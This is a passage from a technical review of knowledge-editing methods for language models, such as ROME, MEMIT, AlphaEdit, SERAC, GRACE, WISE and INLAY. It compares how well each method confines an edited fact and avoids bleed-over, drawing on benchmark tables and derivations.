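|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, unedited | 17.7 | 79.7 | 62.0 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.6 | 11.9 | 30.4 |
| GPT-J, ROME with SADR | 96.4 | 27.8 | 49.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, unedited | 9.5 | 92.7 | 64.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, ROME | 99.5 | 29.4 | 52.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, ROME with SADR | 96.9 | 47.7 | 58.5 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B, unedited | 17.6 | 83.8 | 58.3 |
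| GPT-NeoX 20B, ROME | 98.8 | 15.1 | 8.8 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B, ROME with SADR | 96.1 | 34.9 | 35.0 |

SADR recovers much of the loss on neighbors but far less of the loss on the subject's other relations. In the table, the 20-billion-parameter model does much worse on neighbors than the smaller GPT-J, although Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues saw preliminary signs in 2023 that specificity improves with model size.

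Wang and colleagues describe the loss as minimal, and scores on rephrased prompts fell by about three points. The new answer's average probability on those prompts fell further, from 77% to 54% on GPT-J and from 64% to 47% on Llama 3. The score doesn't reflect the size of this drop because it only requires "New York" to be more probable than "Paris". I still think the trade is a good one for most uses, though it weakens the edit. Each edit to GPT-J also took 9.7 seconds instead of 7.8. All of these tests used one edit at a time.

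### EVOKE and editing overfit

Zhang and colleagues set out to explain why edited models fail at questions that need an extra step of reasoning. If an edit makes Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft, the model should be able to work out which college the founder of Microsoft attended, but it may answer "Steve Jobs" instead. On such questions, the average probability that GPT-J gave to the edit's new answer rose from 0.27% before editing to 41% after editing with ROME.

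They call this editing overfit and attribute it to the training signal. Nearly every editing method maximizes the probability of the new answer after one short statement, so the model can learn to produce "Steve Jobs" whenever the input contains "Microsoft" or "is founded by", without learning the edited fact itself.

Their benchmark, EVOKE, has 1,489 edits and four tests in which the new answer is always wrong. One asks multi-step questions like the one about the college. Another repeats the edit before a question about a neighbor, as in CounterFact+. The other two separate the possible triggers by keeping either the subject ("When was Microsoft founded?") or the relation ("Who is the founder of Amazon?"). The main score is the share of prompts on which the right answer is more probable than the new one, so higher is better, although its name is the Editing Overfit Score. These are the results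 for GPT-J, with the success rate on rephrased edits alongside:

| Editor | Rephrased edit | Multi-step | Edit sentence first | Same subject | Same relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 94.2 | 64.8 | 80.4 | 84.3 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 45.4 | 85.8 | 56.3 | 77.1 | 80.2 |
| MEND | 54.2 | 84.4 | 29.4 | 33.8 | 53.1 |
| ROME | 99.3 | 34.9 | 32.6 | 6.8 | 79.6 |
| MEMIT | 95.2 | 50.5 | 39.3 | 17.7 | 82.1 |

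For ROME and MEMIT, the subject clearly triggers the leak. They barely affect other subjects with the same relation, but after a ROME edit the right answer is more probable than the edited answer on only 7% of questions about the subject's other relations. MEND edits leak to prompts that share either the subject or the relation. On multi-step questions, ROME also raised the right answer's average probability, from 5% to 18%. This means the model had learned something useful about the new fact, but the edited answer was often still more probable.

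Common remedies for overfitting did little. Relaxing the cap on weight changes made edits more successful but worsened overfitting, and making many edits at once barely helped. Training on paraphrases of the edit also increased overfitting, probably because the model learned to give the new answer under even more wordings. Adding other facts about the same subject helped on all four tests.

Zhang and colleagues then propose Learn the Inference (LTI), which uses the unedited model as a teacher. They give that model a question along with a prompt such as "Imagine that Microsoft is founded by Steve Jobs." During the edit, two KL terms pull the edited model's representation of the subject and its output probabilities toward those of the prompted model. Adding LTI to ROME raised its score on GPT-J from 6.8 to 28.4 on the subject's other relations and from 34.9 to 69.8 on multi-step questions,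 but success on rephrased edits fell from 99.3% to 96.3%.

Researchers still use EVOKE. *REACT* (2025) tests a newer editor on it. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) uses it partly because its multi-step questions are complete sentences, which suit chat models better than unfinished sentences that the model must complete.

### Where the two explanations agree and differ

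Both explanations attribute the problem to an objective that rewards only the new answer, which encourages a shortcut from the subject to that answer. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) adds evidence for such a shortcut, since models edited to make Darrieux's mother tongue English also answered "English" when the question was negated. Editing with a negated prompt had much the same effect.

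The two remedies also give similar scores when applied to ROME on GPT-J. On the subject's other relations, SADR reaches 27.8 and LTI 28.4. On neighbor prompts preceded by the edit sentence, SADR reaches 49.4 and LTI 49.7. The data sets only partly overlap, so the match may be partly luck, but I take it as a sign that both methods suppress the same shortcut.

Attention drift describes a mechanism inside the model, which the patching experiment tests directly, while editing overfit describes a pattern of answers and a plausible cause in training without locating it in the network. But overfit covers more cases. MEND gives the new answer to questions about other subjects even when the prompt never names the edited one, so excess attention to that name can't be the reason. When Wang and colleagues added their attention penalty to MEND, its score on the edited subject's other relations rose from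 24.5 to 39.7, while its ordinary Neighborhood Score only went from 11.8 to 11.9.

Neither explanation accounts for all of the damage to the subject's other facts. In Llama-2 7B, a MEMIT edit lowered the average probability of the right answers to these questions from 42% to 9% and raised that of the edit's new answer from under 1% to 39%. LTI brought the new answer back down to 9%, but the right answer recovered only to 11%, so most of the probability removed from the new answer went to other wrong answers or different wordings. Wang and colleagues suspect that edits can erase or obscure the model's stored information about the subject, which would also fit the many third answers that Takahashi and colleagues found in their small models.

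## What editors try to preserve while making the edit

A weight editor cannot hold a model's output fixed on every input outside an edit's scope, so it holds a smaller preservation sample fixed, such as a set of questions or a statistical summary of ordinary text. This sample in effect defines the complement (the inputs that must stay unchanged), because the editor's objective does not penalize changes anywhere else, though papers usually treat the sample as a technical detail.

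### Learned editors and their sampled questions

De Cao and colleagues were open about letting a finite data set stand for all other predictions. Their editor, KE, is a network that takes the fact to be changed as input and returns a change to the model's weights. They trained it to solve

$$\min \sum_{\hat x \in P} \mathcal{L}(\hat x, a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{x' \in O} D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p(\cdot \mid x') \,\|\, p'(\cdot \mid x')\bigr) \le m$$

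where *P* contains the edited question and sometimes its paraphrases, $\mathcal{L}$ is the edited model's loss on the new answer *a*, *O* is the finite data set, and *m* is a margin. They began with a loose margin and multiplied it by 0.8 whenever the editor succeeded on more than 90% of the edits.

Solving the constrained problem exactly is intractable, so De Cao and colleagues replaced the strict limit with a penalty and estimated the KL sum from random samples of *O*. This penalty applies only while they train the editor. When someone later uses KE on a new fact, no step checks how that edit affects the model's answers to the questions in *O*.

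Even so, the choice of what to hold fixed made a large difference. De Cao and colleagues also trained the same editor with a limit on the size of the weight change, in place of the limit on KL:

| What the method limits | Fact-checking: edits that take | Fact-checking: other predictions kept | Question answering: edits that take | Question answering: other predictions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
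| KL divergence on *O* | 98.80 | 98.14 | 94.65 | 98.73 |
| Size of the weight change | 99.10 | 45.10 | 99.10 | 46.66 |
| Nothing (fine-tuning all layers) | 100.0 | 86.95 | 100.0 | 67.55 |

Fact-checking has only two labels, so an editor that leaves 45% of the other predictions unchanged does worse than random guessing. It also does much worse than plain fine-tuning.

KE's constraint protects inputs that resemble *O*, and in these tests the other predictions came from the same task as *O*. KE protected neighbors of the edited subject much less well. When Meng and colleagues tried KE on GPT-2 XL, the edited model's Neighborhood Score on CounterFact was 30.9, compared with 78.1 for the unedited model. Training KE on CounterFact lowered the score to 6.9.

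MEND has a similar loss. For each training edit, Mitchell and colleagues draw one extra input independently of the edit and minimize the KL divergence on that input plus 0.1 times the loss on the edit. The extra inputs come from data the model already handles: zsRE questions for models trained on zsRE, Natural Questions for the larger T5 models, and web text for GPT-Neo and GPT-J. A randomly drawn input is almost always far from the edit in subject, so the training rarely penalizes changes to closely related facts. In one example, after they edited a small T5 model to name Andrés Manuel López Obrador as president of Mexico, it also named him as vice president. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that their unrelated examples "are not challenging enough" and suggest searching for harder ones.

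They also added the same KL loss directly to fine-tuning, which showed that preserving other outputs can reduce edit success. On GPT-Neo, the rise in perplexity on other text shrank from 0.195 to 0.026, but edit success fell from 55% to 40%. On GPT-J, edit success fell from 80% to 36%, while the rise in perplexity shrank only from 0.125 to 0.109.

### ROME's sentence about the subject

ROME has two separate safeguards. One is the KL term on "The Louvre is a", which is part of the search for the new output vector. For a candidate vector *z*, the search minimizes

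$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\ln p_z(\text{Rome} \mid x_j + \text{prompt}) \;+\; D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p_z(\cdot \mid \text{The Louvre is a}) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid \text{The Louvre is a})\bigr)$$

Here $p_z$ denotes the model's probabilities when *z* replaces the layer's output at the end of the subject's name. The $x_j$ are short random texts put before the prompt so that *z* works in different contexts. The preservation sample in the second term is the opening of a single sentence.

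ROME's formula swaps the two models in the KL divergence that KE and MEND use. Suppose the unedited model continues "The Louvre is a" with "museum" or "palace", each with probability 0.5, and the edited model gives them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. The divergence is 0.64 nats in ROME's version and 1.61 in KE and MEND's. ROME's term therefore penalizes the loss of an existing description fairly lightly, and the appearance of a new one, such as "university campus", much more heavily.

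Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification*, repeated ROME's single edits on zsRE without the KL term. Edit success went from 96.22% to 96.20%, and locality from 98.39% to 98.28%. They correctly conclude that the term has a negligible effect on standard metrics for a single edit. But these metrics are a poor guide to what the term does, because it protects the identity of the edited subject, and zsRE's unrelated questions are about other subjects. A better test would remove the term, edit a fact about the Louvre, and check whether the model still writes about it as a museum.

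### ROME and MEMIT: statistics from Wikipedia

ROME's other safeguard, which covers everything else, is the matrix *C* in its edit formula. Meng and colleagues compute *C* as a summary of the keys that a sample of Wikipedia text produces.

MEMIT uses the same kind of summary for many edits at once. In the general form that Liu and colleagues give in their study of specificity scores, the editor has *n* edited keys $e_i$ with desired outputs $v_i$, and *u* sampled keys $k_j$. It looks for the weight change Δ that minimizes

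$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \|(W + \Delta)e_i - v_i\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{u} \|\Delta k_j\|^2$$

The first sum is small when the edits take, and the second when the sampled keys still produce their old outputs. Write *E* and *V* for the matrices whose columns are the edited keys and their desired outputs. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$(WE + \Delta E - V)E^\top + \lambda \Delta C = 0$$

and solving for Δ gives MEMIT's update:

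$$\Delta = (V - WE)\,E^\top (EE^\top + \lambda C)^{-1}$$

ROME requires the edited key to return its new output exactly, whereas MEMIT balances fitting the new outputs against preserving existing ones. MEMIT updates layers one at a time and recomputes the activations after each update.

This sample gives little protection to directions that ordinary text rarely uses, as the leak fractions showed. *C* also contains only sums over the sample, with no labels for which keys belong to the Eiffel Tower, so the formula cannot give the Louvre's closest neighbors special protection.

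At a fixed λ, preservation counts for relatively less in a batch of 2,000 edits than in a batch of ten, because the first sum grows with every edit while the second stays the same. Reusing the same precomputed *C* for a later batch also leaves the earlier edits almost unprotected, because its statistics come from before any edit.

### AlphaEdit's projection

AlphaEdit uses the same statistics to build a filter. It splits *C* into its principal directions, selects those in which the sampled keys have almost no component, and builds a matrix *P* that keeps only the part of a key lying in those directions. The weight change is then Δ*P* instead of Δ. *P* removes almost all of a sampled key, so the key's output stays almost the same.

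With preservation of the sample built in, the objective can concentrate on the edits. As Gu and colleagues write it out, AlphaEdit minimizes

$$\|(W + \Delta P)E - V\|^2 + \|\Delta P E_{\text{prev}}\|^2 + \|\Delta P\|^2$$

where $E_{\text{prev}}$ holds the keys of earlier edits. The second term therefore adds earlier edits to the preservation sample, and the third keeps the weight change small.

The filter can leave rare facts unprotected, as a two-component example shows. Suppose ordinary keys have large first components and tiny second ones, so that *P* keeps only the second component. An edit to the key (1, 1) then leaves the output for (1, 0) unchanged but, ignoring the two penalty terms, changes the output for (0, 1) by the full amount intended for (1, 1). If (0, 1) belongs to an obscure museum that Wikipedia hardly mentions, AlphaEdit protects common text but changes the output for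 the museum.

How much the filter protects depends on the cutoff the method uses to separate used from unused directions. Gu and colleagues report that the protected space has fewer than 20 dimensions out of more than 10,000, but this holds for only one of the five layers they edited. Each layer has 14,336 dimensions, and they measured ranks between 14,293 and 14,326, which leaves 10 to 43 dimensions.

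They also contradict themselves about what the 10 to 43 directions are. In some passages, the projection *P* has nearly full rank, so edits can use all but 10 to 43 directions. In others, the sample's matrix *C* has nearly full rank, so edits can use only 10 to 43. The first reading is much more plausible, because nearly all of Fang and colleagues' 2,000 edits succeeded, and edits confined to 43 directions could hardly install thousands of different facts.

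On that reading, the guarantee covers very few of the space's dimensions, although counting dimensions exaggerates the problem. The protected directions are the ones ordinary keys use most, so they may account for much of the activity in typical text. But the differences between subjects could easily lie in the unprotected directions. This would help explain why AlphaEdit changed the model's output distribution more than MEMIT did in Liu and colleagues' comparison of ten editors.

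### The case that every edit does hidden damage

Gu and colleagues argue that least-squares editors, including ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, cannot in general isolate an edit from unrelated activations, and that even a single edit causes damage that the usual tests miss.

In their opening example, Gu and colleagues edit a Llama model to answer "Yes" when asked whether Klay Thompson has ever changed teams. Before the edit, the model's answer about Steph Curry correctly gave the Golden State Warriors as his only team. Afterward, the answer wrongly included a championship with the Toronto Raptors. The edit still scored 1.0 on both edit success and locality. They explain that these metrics typically compare only the first generated token with the reference answer, and the answer about Curry began with "The Golden State Warriors" both times.

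The example gives good reason to be wary of first-token tests, but it is weak evidence about how often edits cause such damage. In another run of the Thompson edit, in the paper's appendix, the unedited model already contradicts itself by answering "No" and then saying that Thompson has changed teams. Several other examples there show edits that failed. One was meant to change Emmanuel Macron's birth year to 1900, but the model still gave 1977 and added that he was not born in 1900, yet the edit counted as fully successful. These cases are evidence of a poor success test, not of bleed-over.

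#### The theoretical argument

Gu and colleagues derive an upper bound on how much the output for a protected input can change, based on how much that input overlaps with the direction of the edit. The bound limits the possible damage but can't establish that damage must occur.

They then argue that unless all the protected keys are parallel to the edited one, the gradients for making the edit and preserving the other keys cannot cancel, and no solution satisfies both goals. MEMIT's formula is a counterexample to the first claim because it gives the point where the two gradients cancel, and that point exists for keys in any arrangement. An editor can also satisfy both goals fully unless the edited key is a linear combination of the protected ones, as the algebra for ROME showed. Parallel keys are the worst case for isolation because changing the output for one necessarily changes the outputs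 for the others.

#### Protecting five entities

One experiment on Llama-2 7B added a penalty to ROME for any overlap between the edit and the activations of five randomly chosen entities. It used 300 zsRE edits and counted the optimization steps each edit needed before its loss fell below 0.05. ROME's usual budget is about 25 steps. Raising the penalty's weight from 0.00001 to 0.01 increased the number of steps from 21 to 371. At penalty weights above 0.05, the edits did not converge within 1,000 steps, even though the penalty was far smaller than the loss on the edit.

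An exact edit should exist, because the keys have 11,008 components and the edited key is almost certainly not a linear combination of the five others. The failure must therefore come from how the search works, although Gu and colleagues take it as proof of an inherent conflict.

The problem may be how Gu and colleagues set up their experiment. ROME's search optimizes only the output vector, which doesn't affect how much of the edit leaks to other inputs. Gu and colleagues describe the optimized vector as the one that selects inputs, but they compare its length with that of a typical activation with 4,096 components, the width of the layer's output. If their penalty acted on the output vector, it made it harder for the edit to produce "Rome" without changing how far the edit leaked. They also report only the number of steps and not whether the model kept its facts about the five entities.

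As edits accumulated, the optimized vectors grew longer with all three methods, and a stricter cap on their size slowed the growth without stopping it. This fits the gradual decline other researchers have found after many edits, but it isn't evidence about the effects of a single edit.

#### The uncertainty test

To detect damage after one edit, Gu and colleagues ask the same question in six ways and sample five responses to each. The paraphrases range from a change of one word to metaphor. A sentence-embedding model turns each response into a vector $h_{ij}$, with *j* for the paraphrase and *i* for the response. They compute the spread within each paraphrase and the spread between the paraphrases' averages:

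$$A = \frac{1}{30}\sum_{j=1}^{6}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\|h_{ij} - \bar h_j\|, \qquad B = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{j<l}\|\bar h_j - \bar h_l\|$$

The uncertainty is the mean of *A* and *B*, and the score is its relative increase after the edit. These are some of the increases for Llama 3 8B:

| Editor | zsRE | Recent Wikidata facts | Counterfactual Wikidata facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 44% | 58% | 47% |
| MEMIT | 42% | 55% | 50% |
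| AlphaEdit | 31% | 49% | 24% |
| Fine-tuning | 57% | 84% | 26% |
| MEND | 38% | 56% | 35% |
| IKE | 40% | 79% | 16% |

Uncertainty rose in every tested combination of model, editor and data set. But most of the questions are paraphrases of the edited question, so they lie inside the edit's scope, and the rise need not mean that any fact outside the scope changed. For example, if a model answers "Rome" to four paraphrases about the Louvre and "Paris" to the other two, its uncertainty goes up because the edit failed to generalize.

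IKE fits Gu and colleagues' conclusion even less well. They list it among the methods that update parameters, but it works through the prompt alone, and uncertainty still rises by 16% to 79%. A conflict between the new answer and what the model learned in training can explain this rise, but interference between facts stored in the weights can't. The same conflict would also affect the methods that edit weights.

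For Llama 3, the instructions also told the model to say "I don't know" when unsure. If the model gave that reply to every version of a question before the edit and answered some versions afterward, it would look less stable for that reason alone. A useful control would be an edit that installs the answer the model already gives.

Some of the results for Llama-2 are closer to a specificity test. On the two Wikidata sets, the procedure has the model state another supposed fact about the subject, then paraphrases a question about that fact. Uncertainty rose by 12% and 43% after ROME edits and by 22% and 86% after MEMIT edits. In the printed example, though, the supposed fact is an invented television role for Basil Hamilton, so part of what changed may have been unstable guesses.

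Two annotators rated answers to 20 edited questions and related ones from 0 to 5, to check the score against human judgment. ROME had the lowest ratings after editing and the largest rise in uncertainty (54%), followed by MEMIT (43%) and AlphaEdit (35%). But ratings fell most for MEMIT, by an average of 0.68 across the three kinds of question, compared with 0.60 for ROME and 0.43 for AlphaEdit. ROME's answers were also rated much lower before any edit, at 3.05 on the main questions against 3.90 for AlphaEdit, which is odd if all three methods started from the same model.

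Ratings of related questions fell for all three editors, which is the paper's best evidence of hidden damage. Together with the Curry example, this supports the claim that a single edit can harm nearby answers while first-token metrics stay high, but not that every least-squares edit must do so.

### The Covariance Trap

Wikipedia statistics can also make an edit less reliable for the edited subject itself. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (Liu, Si and colleagues, 2026) studied batches of edits that change several facts about one subject. It started from MEMIT-Merge, a variant of MEMIT that finds one output vector for all the new facts. On Qwen2.5-7B, 99.2% of MEMIT-Merge's edits succeeded when the prompt had the same form as the edit, but only 75.5% did when the prompt was a question with instructions on how to answer.

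The subject's key depends slightly on the wording around it. Keys for the same fact phrased as a statement, a question and an instruction had cosine similarities of about 0.9. MEMIT's formula contains the inverse of *C*, which gives extra weight to directions that are rare in keys from ordinary text. If a change of wording moves the key in one of those directions, the formula amplifies the difference.

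For example, suppose $C = \text{diag}(100, 1)$, the edited key is (1, 0.1), and the same subject has the key (1, 0) when it appears in an instruction. The two keys have a cosine similarity of 0.995, but under ROME's formula the edit applies to the second key at only 50% of its strength. If $C$ were the identity matrix, the edit would apply at 99%.

But (1, 0) could just as well be the key of a different subject, and then the statistics would have usefully halved the leak. The formula treats the two cases identically, so whatever makes an edit more robust to wording also makes it leak more into similar keys of other subjects.

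Liu, Si and colleagues measured how far a change of wording moved the layer's output. On Qwen, the average shift was 26.1 with the usual statistics and 17.4 with the identity matrix. They compared this with a tolerance, the largest random disturbance of the output vector that still left the new answer in place. The tolerance was 92.9 for single edits and 23.3 for several edits to one subject. They argue that several edits to one subject fail because the shift of 26.1 exceeds their tolerance, and that single edits avoid this because their tolerance is so large. They link that large tolerance to editing overfit.

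The measured amplification is moderate, a factor of 1.5 on Qwen and about 1.2 on Llama 3.1. The paper's derivation predicts a far larger effect, but it contains a mistake. It assumes that the change in the key, δ, satisfies $E^\top C^{-1}\delta \approx 0$. The update multiplies by $E^\top$ after applying the inverse matrix, so under that assumption the disturbance would vanish. The amplification must come from the overlap between $E$ and $C^{-1}\delta$, which the derivation assumes is close to zero.

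The comparison with the tolerance is also only approximate, because the tolerance was measured with noise in random directions, while a change in the key mostly makes the edit stronger or weaker along one direction. On Llama, the identity matrix reduced the disturbance from 2.6 to 2.2, which is still above the tolerance of 1.7.

Their editor, RoSE, replaces *C* with the identity matrix:

$$\Delta = (V - WE)\,E^\top (EE^\top + I)^{-1}$$

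RoSE also averages the search for the output vector over eight phrasings of each fact, to increase the tolerance. With both changes, 86.7% of edits on Qwen succeeded under instructions. RoSE gathers no statistics from text. It penalizes a change equally in every direction, whether or not any real input uses that direction, which is still a choice about what to preserve.

Liu, Si and colleagues consider the Wikipedia statistics (*C*) redundant because keys of different subjects are already nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.04 on Qwen and 0.11 on Llama. On Qwen, locality under instructions was 63.3 for RoSE, 63.8 for MEMIT-Merge and 64.3 for the unedited model. The differences were similarly small on Llama. Removing *C* therefore did little visible harm, but this locality score checks answers about unrelated facts, and every editor they tested scored within about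 one point of the unedited model. They report no KL divergence. Their batches are also small, and tiny overlaps between keys can add up over thousands of edits. On Llama, RoSE's overall score fell from 67.3 after 20 successive edits to 59.2 after 40.

You also can't identify the pairs most at risk from an average similarity near zero. The keys for "iPhone 11" and "iPhone 16" had a similarity of about 0.5. When RoSE or MEMIT-Merge (which uses the Wikipedia statistics) was used to change who released the iPhone 16 to Elon Musk, the model also output his name for the iPhone 11.

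## Storing edits outside the weights and deciding when they apply

With a gated editor such as SERAC, an edit can affect an input only if the gate opens. Let $g(x)$ be 1 if the gate opens for input $x$ and 0 if it stays closed, and let $q$ be the output of the stored edit. Then

$$p'(\cdot \mid x) = \begin{cases} p(\cdot \mid x) & \text{if } g(x) = 0 \\ q(\cdot \mid x) & \text{if } g(x) = 1 \end{cases}$$

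When the gate is closed, the model meets the strict requirement exactly, because the probability of every token is unchanged. Bleed-over can therefore come only from false firing, when the gate opens for an input outside the edit's scope. The share of out-of-scope inputs that open the gate is an upper limit on the share whose output changes. The drawback is that a false firing usually changes the output a lot, because the stored edit then determines the answer.

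### SERAC's classifier and its hard negatives

Mitchell and colleagues train SERAC's scope classifier on pairs of a stored edit and an input, labeled 1 if the input is in scope and 0 if not. Of the two designs they tried, the faster one turns each text into a vector and computes the probability that the input is in scope from the distance between the two vectors. The other reads both texts together, which is slower because it must run once for every stored edit.

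The classifier can learn where an edit's scope ends only from its negative examples. If these were all random trivia, then after an edit about one warship, it could learn to treat questions about any warship as in scope. Mitchell and colleagues therefore added hard negatives, which are inputs that resemble the edit but lie outside its scope. For example, one edit changes the USS Lawrence's vessel type, and its hard negative asks for the USS Sumner's. They ranked candidate questions by similarity to the edit, skipped the 50 closest in case some were rephrasings of the edit, and sampled from the next 50.

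This is how often the classifier decided correctly on question answering and on fact-checking, where the edits are pieces of evidence and the inputs are claims:

| Input | Question answering | Fact-checking |
|---|---|---|
| In scope, easy | 98.5% | 90.9% (easy and hard together) |
| In scope, hard | 85.5% | |
| Out of scope, easy | 99.6% | 99.3% |
| Out of scope, hard | 96.7% | 70.6% |

Hard negatives in fact-checking often differ from the edit only in a number or a date, such as 105,000 coronavirus deaths instead of 111,000. A single vector for a whole sentence may not preserve that difference. The editor changed 24.7% of the predictions that should have stayed the same when it used the vector design, and 7.4% when the classifier processed both texts together.

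Some of the decisions counted as errors may be correct. In one example, the edit states that fewer than half of the 16 teams in an American football conference reached the Super Bowl between 1995 and 2018. The hard negative makes the same claim about 1995 to 2017. The shorter period lies inside the longer one, so the edit implies the hard negative, which arguably belongs in scope.

SERAC's second model answered only 4.2% of the hard out-of-scope questions correctly, so accuracy on these questions depends almost entirely on the classifier not sending them to that model.

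### GRACE's radius

Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Aging with GRACE*, replaced the trained classifier with a distance test. GRACE attaches a table to one layer of the model. For each edit, the table stores the vector that enters the layer (the key), a replacement for the layer's output, and a radius. For a new input, GRACE finds the nearest key and, if the distance is below that key's radius, uses the stored output instead of the layer's own. In GPT-style models, it replaces the output only at the last token of the prompt.

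Here is an invented example with the key for "The Louvre is located in":

| Input | Should the edit apply? | Distance from the key |
|---|---|---|
| "Where is the Louvre?" | yes | 0.4 |
| "When was the Louvre built?" | no | 0.8 |
| "Which city would I visit to see the Louvre?" | yes | 1.1 |
| "The Musée d'Orsay is located in" | no | 1.4 |
| "In which country is the Louvre?" | yes | 1.9 |
| "Write a sonnet about rain" | no | 5.0 |

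With a radius of 0.5, the edit applies to one of the three in-scope inputs and to nothing out of scope. With a radius of 1.2, it applies to two of them, but also to the question about when the museum was built. With a radius of 2, it applies to all three, but also to that question and the one about the Musée d'Orsay. No radius sorts these inputs correctly, because one unrelated fact lies closer to the key than one of the paraphrases does. The problem can only be fixed by representing the inputs differently.

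Hartvigsen and colleagues describe the same trade-off. Their method, GRACE, adjusts the radius around each key as edits arrive. If a new edit lands near an existing key and has the same answer, that key's radius grows. If the answers differ, GRACE adds a second key and sets both radii to half the distance between the two keys. On a small T5 model, GRACE stored 1,000 zsRE edits with 137 keys, and many of those edits were rephrasings of the same questions.

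The results also show false firing. After those edits, the model's score on its original test questions fell from 0.72 to 0.69. The weights had not changed, so only an open gate could have lowered the score. A BERT model that sorts US Supreme Court opinions by topic fell from 99% to 81% accuracy on older opinions after 381 edits, so the gate must have opened on at least 18% of those opinions. Some of them may belong to topics that the edits were meant to relabel.

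GRACE did much worse on paraphrases in larger GPT-style models. In *WISE*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested it on LLaMA-2-7B with zsRE. After 1,000 edits it gave the new answer to 93% of the original questions but only 8% of the rephrased ones, and it left every unrelated answer unchanged. They tried initial radii from 1 to 500, and none helped. A large initial radius shrinks as soon as an edit with a different answer lands inside it. They also suspect that the last token's activations represent the meaning of a prompt poorly in these models.

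Narrow radii can't fully explain these results, though. The unedited LLaMA scored 0.36 on zsRE, and GRACE also scored 0.36 on rephrased questions after one edit, as expected if the gate stayed closed. But a closed gate can't explain the drop to 0.08. If both figures use the same scoring, GRACE must have answered some paraphrases from the wrong entry.

Singh's score of zero for GRACE on CounterFact is even stranger, because it includes prompts that use the edit's original wording, which should match the key exactly. On zsRE with GPT-J, GRACE scored 0.01 on the original questions, while the unedited model scored 0.22. A fault in the setup seems a more likely cause of these scores than narrow keys.

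### WISE's side memory

WISE stores its edits in a copy of one weight matrix from a middle-to-late layer. Wang and colleagues train only this copy, the side memory, and keep the original for all other inputs. The gate depends on how differently the two matrices treat an input. If $k(x)$ is the key, $W$ the original matrix and $W'$ the copy, it computes

$$\Delta(x) = \|(W' - W)\,k(x)\|$$

and opens if $\Delta(x)$ exceeds a threshold. This number is the size of the change that the edits would make to the layer's output. In ROME, a small leak changes the output a little. WISE's gate removes small leaks completely and lets large ones through at full strength.

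To separate the two groups, Wang and colleagues add a penalty during editing. For an edited input $x_e$ and an unrelated input $x_i$, it is

$$\max(0, \Delta(x_i) - 5) + \max(0, 20 - \Delta(x_e)) + \max(0, 10 - (\Delta(x_e) - \Delta(x_i)))$$

If an edit has a Δ of 18 and an unrelated text has a Δ of 6, the penalty is 1 + 2 + 0 = 3. Training then raises the edit's Δ and lowers the unrelated text's Δ. The unrelated texts are a preservation sample like those that weight editors use, except that here they train the gate.

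After 1,000 zsRE edits to LLaMA-2-7B, WISE left all unrelated answers unchanged with the penalty, but only 72% without it. The penalty also lowered edit success from 84% to 77% and success on rephrased questions from 79% to 72%.

The perfect score comes from an easy test. One edit concerns which continent Berkner Island belongs to, and the unrelated question paired with it asks who wins football's golden boot in a tie. Singh tested WISE on CounterFact's harder neighborhood prompts, and it still left at least 99.9% of answers unchanged on three models. But it gave the new answer to only 44% of rephrased prompts on GPT-J and 31% on Mistral-7B, compared with 86% on Qwen2.5-7B. The gate may stay closed too often on the first two models.

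The threshold is the smallest Δ among all the edits so far, so a new edit can lower it but never raise it. One weakly stored edit can therefore loosen the gate for every input. A version of WISE with several side memories must also choose among them. It uses the memory with the largest Δ, which was the right one only about 60% of the time after 3,000 edits. Training each new memory to stay inactive on earlier edits kept this rate near 88%.

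### How much could a perfect gate gain?

In August 2026, Singh reported that common benchmarks give gated editors no credit for deciding when an edit doesn't apply. The evidence comes from INLAY, Singh's own editor. Each INLAY edit is a table row that holds the tokens of the new answer and a vector for the question. If the gate determines that the edit applies, INLAY raises the score of each answer token in turn until the model has produced the whole answer. Writing an edit takes 5 to 15 milliseconds, and deleting the row removes the edit completely.

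Singh first tried to improve the gate. On MQuAKE-CF, a set of questions that combine several facts, gating had lowered accuracy by up to 15.9 percentage points. Raising the confidence threshold from 0.85 to 0.97 changed no decisions, because even the wrong matches had confidence scores above 0.97. Singh then trained a small predictor on how much the best match stood out from the others, which recovered 15.9 points in two of the test conditions.

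Singh tested how much more a better gate could gain by running every possible action on 1,689 queries from CounterFact, WikiUpdate and MQuAKE-CF. The system could recite the stored answer, reason from retrieved evidence, or abstain and let the unedited model answer. An ideal router, which picks a working action whenever one exists, answered 78.74% of the queries correctly. A fixed rule that recites when the edit is a clean fact and otherwise reasons from the evidence had the same accuracy. Abstaining worked on 19 queries, but another action also worked on each of them. The trained predictor's gains therefore came from undoing the harm of the earlier gates.

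The ideal router had no advantage at first because every query asked for the answer after the edit, so the unedited model's answer was almost always wrong. Singh then withheld the relevant edit from memory for half of the queries, which made abstaining the correct choice for them. The ideal router's advantage rose to 0.042, or about 71 queries. On 52 of these, abstaining was the only action that worked. The advantage was 0.0785 on the half with missing edits and 0.0025 on the other half. Singh calls the queries with missing edits artificial negatives, since real users' unrelated questions may look different.

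Singh's conclusion is too broad if it covers everything in these benchmarks. None of the 1,689 queries required abstaining, but CounterFact's neighborhood prompts do. In Singh's appendix, INLAY kept only about 83% of the unedited model's answers to these prompts on GPT-J, Qwen and Mistral. A closed gate changes nothing, so the gate must have opened on at least about 17% of the prompts, even though the memory held only one edit at a time. A perfect gate would have stayed closed and kept all of the answers. On GPT-J, MEMIT and AlphaEdit kept 97% and 98% of them, although fewer than half of their edits took effect.

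Larger memories give a gate more chances to fire wrongly. In a test with 400 edits to GPT-2 XL, INLAY left only 57% of unrelated answers unchanged when the gate used only the best match. Requiring the best match to beat the runner-up by 0.15 raised this to 100%. This check played no part in the main CounterFact results because those tests had only one edit in memory, and so no runner-up.

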